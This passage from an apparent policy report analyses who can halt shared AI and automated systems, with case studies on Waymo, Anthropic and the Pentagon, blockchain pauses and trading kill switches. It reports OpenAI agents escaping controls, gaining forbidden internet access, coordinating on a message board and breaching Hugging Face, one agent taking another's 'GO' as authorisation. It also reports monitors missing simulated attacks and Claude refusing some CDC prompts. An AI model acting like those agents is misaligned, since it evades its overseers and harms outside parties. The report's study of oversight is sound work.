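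The condition that holders know who can halt the system is *partly met*. EU law names the provider, the deployer and the authorities, and OpenAI says publicly that it can stop a customer's agent. But a hospital that buys from a developer may never read the model provider's technical guide, and Goryachev says the limits on a customer's own authority surprise people. The July 2026 incident also led OpenAI to write clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

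There is little data on whether the switches work. OpenAI warns customers that an alert marking a request as paused confirms only that the system has registered a block, not that the agent has stopped. Goryachev asserts, without offering a survey, that most organisations running agents can name a shutdown policy but not the date they last tested it. A useful measurement would be how long an agent takes to stop after an alert, in a real test outside office hours.

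Automatic switches also depend on monitors detecting the problem. Axios reports on tests that Anthropic described in connection with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Over ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, the company's monitoring missed 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

The condition that each holder's gains and losses from a halt be known is *unmet*. The EU duties and OpenAI's procedure do not require holders to reveal the revenue or savings that depend on keeping a system running. Under the American bill, users would learn how an order might affect them, but only after the Secretary had issued it. The bill would also exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This secrecy matters more for a negotiated restart, where a party can exaggerate its losses, than for a halt that one party can make alone.

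The holders have better information about what would make each of them halt the system, so that claim is *partly met*. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule, and the American bill sets thresholds for deaths and damage. The EU triggers leave more to judgement. A hospital and the developer of its AI could read the same error report and disagree about whether it gives them "reason to consider" that the AI presents a risk. Neither could easily predict when the Commission would find a withdrawal necessary and appropriate.

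The condition on knowledge of earlier presses is also *partly met*. Once the EU duties apply, a hospital that suspends the triage AI will have to tell the market authority and the developer or distributor. Other hospitals may hear nothing until the developer takes corrective action. Because these messages are separate, the halt may not become common knowledge even when they all arrive. OpenAI's alerts reach a customer's own systems only if the customer subscribes. The alerts may give no reason, and they do not provide a complete history.

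Within a company that holds a shutdown right, evidence for a halt can also fail to reach the department with the authority to order it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or grasp how much the agents were communicating.

No one has measured what the AI itself knows about these arrangements, but OpenAI's investigation gives some reason for concern. One agent paused because it doubted that it was allowed to run code on another company's system. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. The episode concerned permission to continue rather than an order to stop, but an agent that accepts permission from another agent may also misjudge whose order to halt it should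 obey. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

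## Cases in which one party halted or threatened to halt a shared system

Few disputes over who may halt an AI system have become public, and the best documented ones date from 2026. Blockchain finance and stock trading have longer records, because several parties in those fields have had the power to stop the same software for years.

### Waymo's driverless cars on freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, and until November 2026 it carried passengers on freeways in five of them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* recounts that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

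On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to "evaluate our performance".

Other parties can also stop a Waymo car, but they mostly rely on the company or the car to do it. The table draws on California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) and Waymo's *In-car features*.

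| Party | What it can stop | What the stop depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | All or part of the service in California | Waymo obeying the order |
| Waymo | All or part of the service in every state | Nobody else |
| Local emergency officials | Driving inside an emergency zone | Waymo directing its cars out within two minutes |
| Police at the roadside | A stationary car, by opening a door | Waymo's staff, if police want manual control |
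| Passenger | Their own ride, by tapping "Pull over" | The car finding a safe place to stop |

Each party can act alone, so this is the any-one-can-halt rule, but the parties differ in what they can do. The two closest to the danger have the least control. The car's start-stop button does nothing in autonomous mode, and nobody can open a door from outside at freeway speed. The car is designed to pull over when it detects flashing lights behind it, but on Interstate 280 the patrol cars were in front. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" in a car that drove through the cones of a freeway construction zone in May. Tapping "Pull over" relies on the same system that misread the road to find a safe place to stop. Carey's argument for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the rest of the AI working properly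 applies here.

In the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, the holder who loses most by halting the system halts it most often. Here, though, the DMV, which earns no fares, acted first, as the experiments with unequal losses would suggest. It acted in November partly because the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections. But Waymo sometimes acts against its own revenue. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company also paused freeway rides nationwide in May, after similar incidents, and resumed them gradually from late July.

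The DMV's halt seems to have prompted Waymo's wider pause, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma one party's action relieves the others of the need to act. A likely reason is that cars in Phoenix could have had the same fault as cars in California, so evidence from one state applied to the others. Waymo may also have wanted to act before other regulators did, and its public statements don't make clear which motive mattered more.

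The ban could still be a mistake of the kind the unilateralist's curse describes. According to Waymo, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. If that ratio held on freeways and every passenger switched to a human driver for the same trip, the ban would lead to 100 injury-causing crashes for every 18 it prevented. Neither condition is certain. The figure isn't specific to freeways, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant software changes make past miles a poor guide to the safety of today's cars. The DMV limited the harm from a possible error by not extending the ban to city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

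Restarting takes more agreement than stopping did. Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV has given no timetable. Meanwhile, the company loses fares and its passengers go without faster trips, while the DMV loses little. The order became public only on 17 November, so for six days people outside the DMV and the company may not have known that the DMV had ordered a halt.

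### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) used Anthropic's AI model Claude on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply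 Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

#### Whether the supplier had a switch

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the company could stop or restrict a model that the military was already using. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and Michael was unsure whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk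 Label*, the government's lawyer said the military feared "an operational veto" and restrictions hidden in the software.

WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court in a 96-page filing that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified military networks. The district court found this undisputed. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its two restrictions were contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. A monitoring tool in the military version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the tool could not intervene. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about back-door access.

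On 27 August the district court set aside one supply chain designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the argument about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

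Both courts' descriptions of Anthropic's control can be true because they concern different periods. Anthropic could not stop the copy of Claude that the department was running, but it could decide whether to supply the next version and how that version would behave. Withholding a new version is similar to not renewing the licence for the chips that stop without one, except that the model keeps running and slowly becomes outdated.

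Restrictions can also interrupt a customer's work without anyone deciding to halt the system. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and the district court saw no sign of malice or negligence.

#### Which veto, and whose threat

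Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic had a veto in Tsebelis's sense over changes to the contract, because they required its agreement, but not over whether Claude ran. The department could stop using Claude whenever it liked, and the district court accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The legal dispute was about the scope of the department's halt, which also covered other agencies and the department's contractors.

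The government's fear resembles hold-up, in which a supplier makes new demands once a customer depends on it. The timing fits poorly, because the two restrictions had always been in the terms for military use and the government asked to change them. Its better argument was that Anthropic might add restrictions in the future. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer saw a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic tried to answer this worry by promising not to use a cutoff as leverage. It offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as a transition took.

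The only explicit threat on record came from the department, and carrying it out meant giving up a system whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In Shavell and Spier's model, a threat that would harm the party making it is believable only if that party has some other reason to carry it out. Here the reason could be the effect on other suppliers, just as a developer might cut off one hospital to make 19 others pay. The district court concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, but the appeals court's majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement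 for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking the label.

The memorandum justifying the ban relied on a mistaken belief that Anthropic had a technical power over deployed models, a claim the government later dropped. A joint test of what Anthropic could do to a deployed model might have resolved that issue before anyone acted, although it wouldn't have settled the disagreement over future versions. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

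### Hugging Face, which had no switch

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was neither a holder nor a principal. It could defend its own computers but had no power to halt the agents, which OpenAI was running. The incident led OpenAI to rewrite its pausing procedure.

The theory of shared switches is of little use to a party that holds no switch. Hugging Face would have had no say under any halting rule among OpenAI's own teams, whether one team could halt the system alone or all had to agree. Even an AI that deferred perfectly to its switch holders would have deferred only to OpenAI.

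OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, Axios reports. Under the 30-minute rule, that would have left ample time for a pause. But OpenAI overhauled its response after the incident, when it already knew what had gone wrong, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar failure. One possible improvement is a duty like California's, which requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from police and other first responders within 30 seconds. A similar duty on AI developers would give outsiders a way to request a pause, although the developer would still decide.

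### Emergency pauses in blockchain finance

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Lending and trading services on it run as programs that hold their users' money, and a thief who finds a flaw in one can empty it within minutes. Many developers therefore build in an emergency pause and have to decide whether a single guardian, a council or everyone who holds voting tokens may use it.

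In September 2021, a faulty update caused the lending service Compound to pay some users far too many reward tokens. Compound had a guardian who could pause certain functions, but not these payments. Correcting the code required a full vote, and the voting and mandatory waiting took about a week. Tokens worth roughly $80 million were at risk at first, and more followed when someone triggered a transfer that refilled the pool. Common knowledge of a fault helps holders who need to act together, but because this fault was public throughout, everyone else also knew where to collect the money.

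Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, has an emergency council in which any nine of the 12 members can act immediately, while ordinary changes go through a slower vote. In an invented example where each member is unreachable one time in ten, independently of the others, a halt that all 12 wanted would fail 2.6% of the time under the nine-member rule and 72% of the time if all 12 had to sign. This is why an emergency council would avoid requiring unanimity.

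Parties can also halt a system without a formal switch. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. *Validators*, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, must approve each transaction with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so those with just over a third can block it. They refused the thief's transactions, which froze about $160 million. The thief had already moved the rest to another blockchain. The validators later voted, with about 90% in favour, to recover the frozen money.

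Sui thus set a low threshold for a freeze and a high one for a permanent decision, much as earlier sections recommended for pausing and retiring the triage AI. The rescue also drew objections, because validators could use the same power that froze the stolen money to freeze anyone's funds.

Some designers guard against such misuse by letting the power to pause expire. Balancer, a trading service, did this for its older pools of money. When an attacker stole more than $100 million in November 2025, Balancer's team could pause the newer pools but not those whose pause period had ended. On the Berachain blockchain, which hosted a related service with the same weakness, validators stopped the entire network, including services unrelated to the flaw.

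The lending system MakerDAO discouraged misuse of its emergency shutdown by making it expensive to trigger. In the version it launched in November 2019, a shutdown required 50,000 of its voting tokens, and whoever contributed tokens lost them. This loss applied even when the shutdown was justified, which gave holders a reason to wait for one another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

### Kill switches in trading

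On 1 August 2012, old code on one of eight servers at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began sending unwanted orders after the firm installed new software on only the other seven. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million.

Knight could have halted its own system. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Knight was the party best able to halt the system, and it failed because it didn't understand the problem, not because of free riding or a breakdown in bargaining.

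Regulators have spread the power to stop a trading algorithm across the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. A US rule adopted in 2010 generally requires a broker that gives customers access to an exchange to keep its risk controls under its direct and exclusive control. EU rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and require exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders too.

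The switches held by the trading firm, the broker and the exchange come closer to the theory's rule that any one party can halt the system than anything in the AI cases, because all three stop the same flow of orders. They also complement one another, because the trading firm knows what its algorithm should be doing, while the broker and the exchange can see abnormal orders even if the firm's monitoring has failed. A broker that ignores abnormal orders risks a penalty, so it has less reason to leave the halt to someone else.

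A kill switch cancels orders that are still waiting, but it can't undo completed trades. Knight ended the morning with billions of dollars' worth of shares it hadn't meant to hold. Speed therefore matters more here than in most discussions of AI oversight. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, taking 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, as OpenAI allows, would have cost about $300 million.

### What the cases leave out

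Threats that succeed seldom become public. Suppose holders threaten a halt 100 times, and the other side quietly gives in 90 times and refuses ten times, with each refusal ending up in court. Someone who studied only the court records would conclude that such threats never work. The public knows about the ultimatum to Anthropic because the company refused it. Hegseth said that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may not have shared those concerns, or they may have preferred to avoid a fight.

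Cases in which a party could have halted the system but didn't are even harder to count. A faulty system that kept running appears in the record only if it caused harm that somebody traced back to it. The blockchain cases are a partial exception because anyone can inspect the transactions, but the public ledger doesn't show how often a guardian considered a pause and decided against it.

No one knows what would have happened without the halt. Waymo's cars might have driven through November without a collision, or one might have hit a road crew the following week. In finance, investigators can at least calculate the cost of each minute of delay. Companies that run AI systems could get closer to an answer by keeping the software running during a pause, without letting it control anything, and recording what it would have done. Waymo's freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel can provide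 similar evidence, because each time the specialist has to take over supports the case for the ban.
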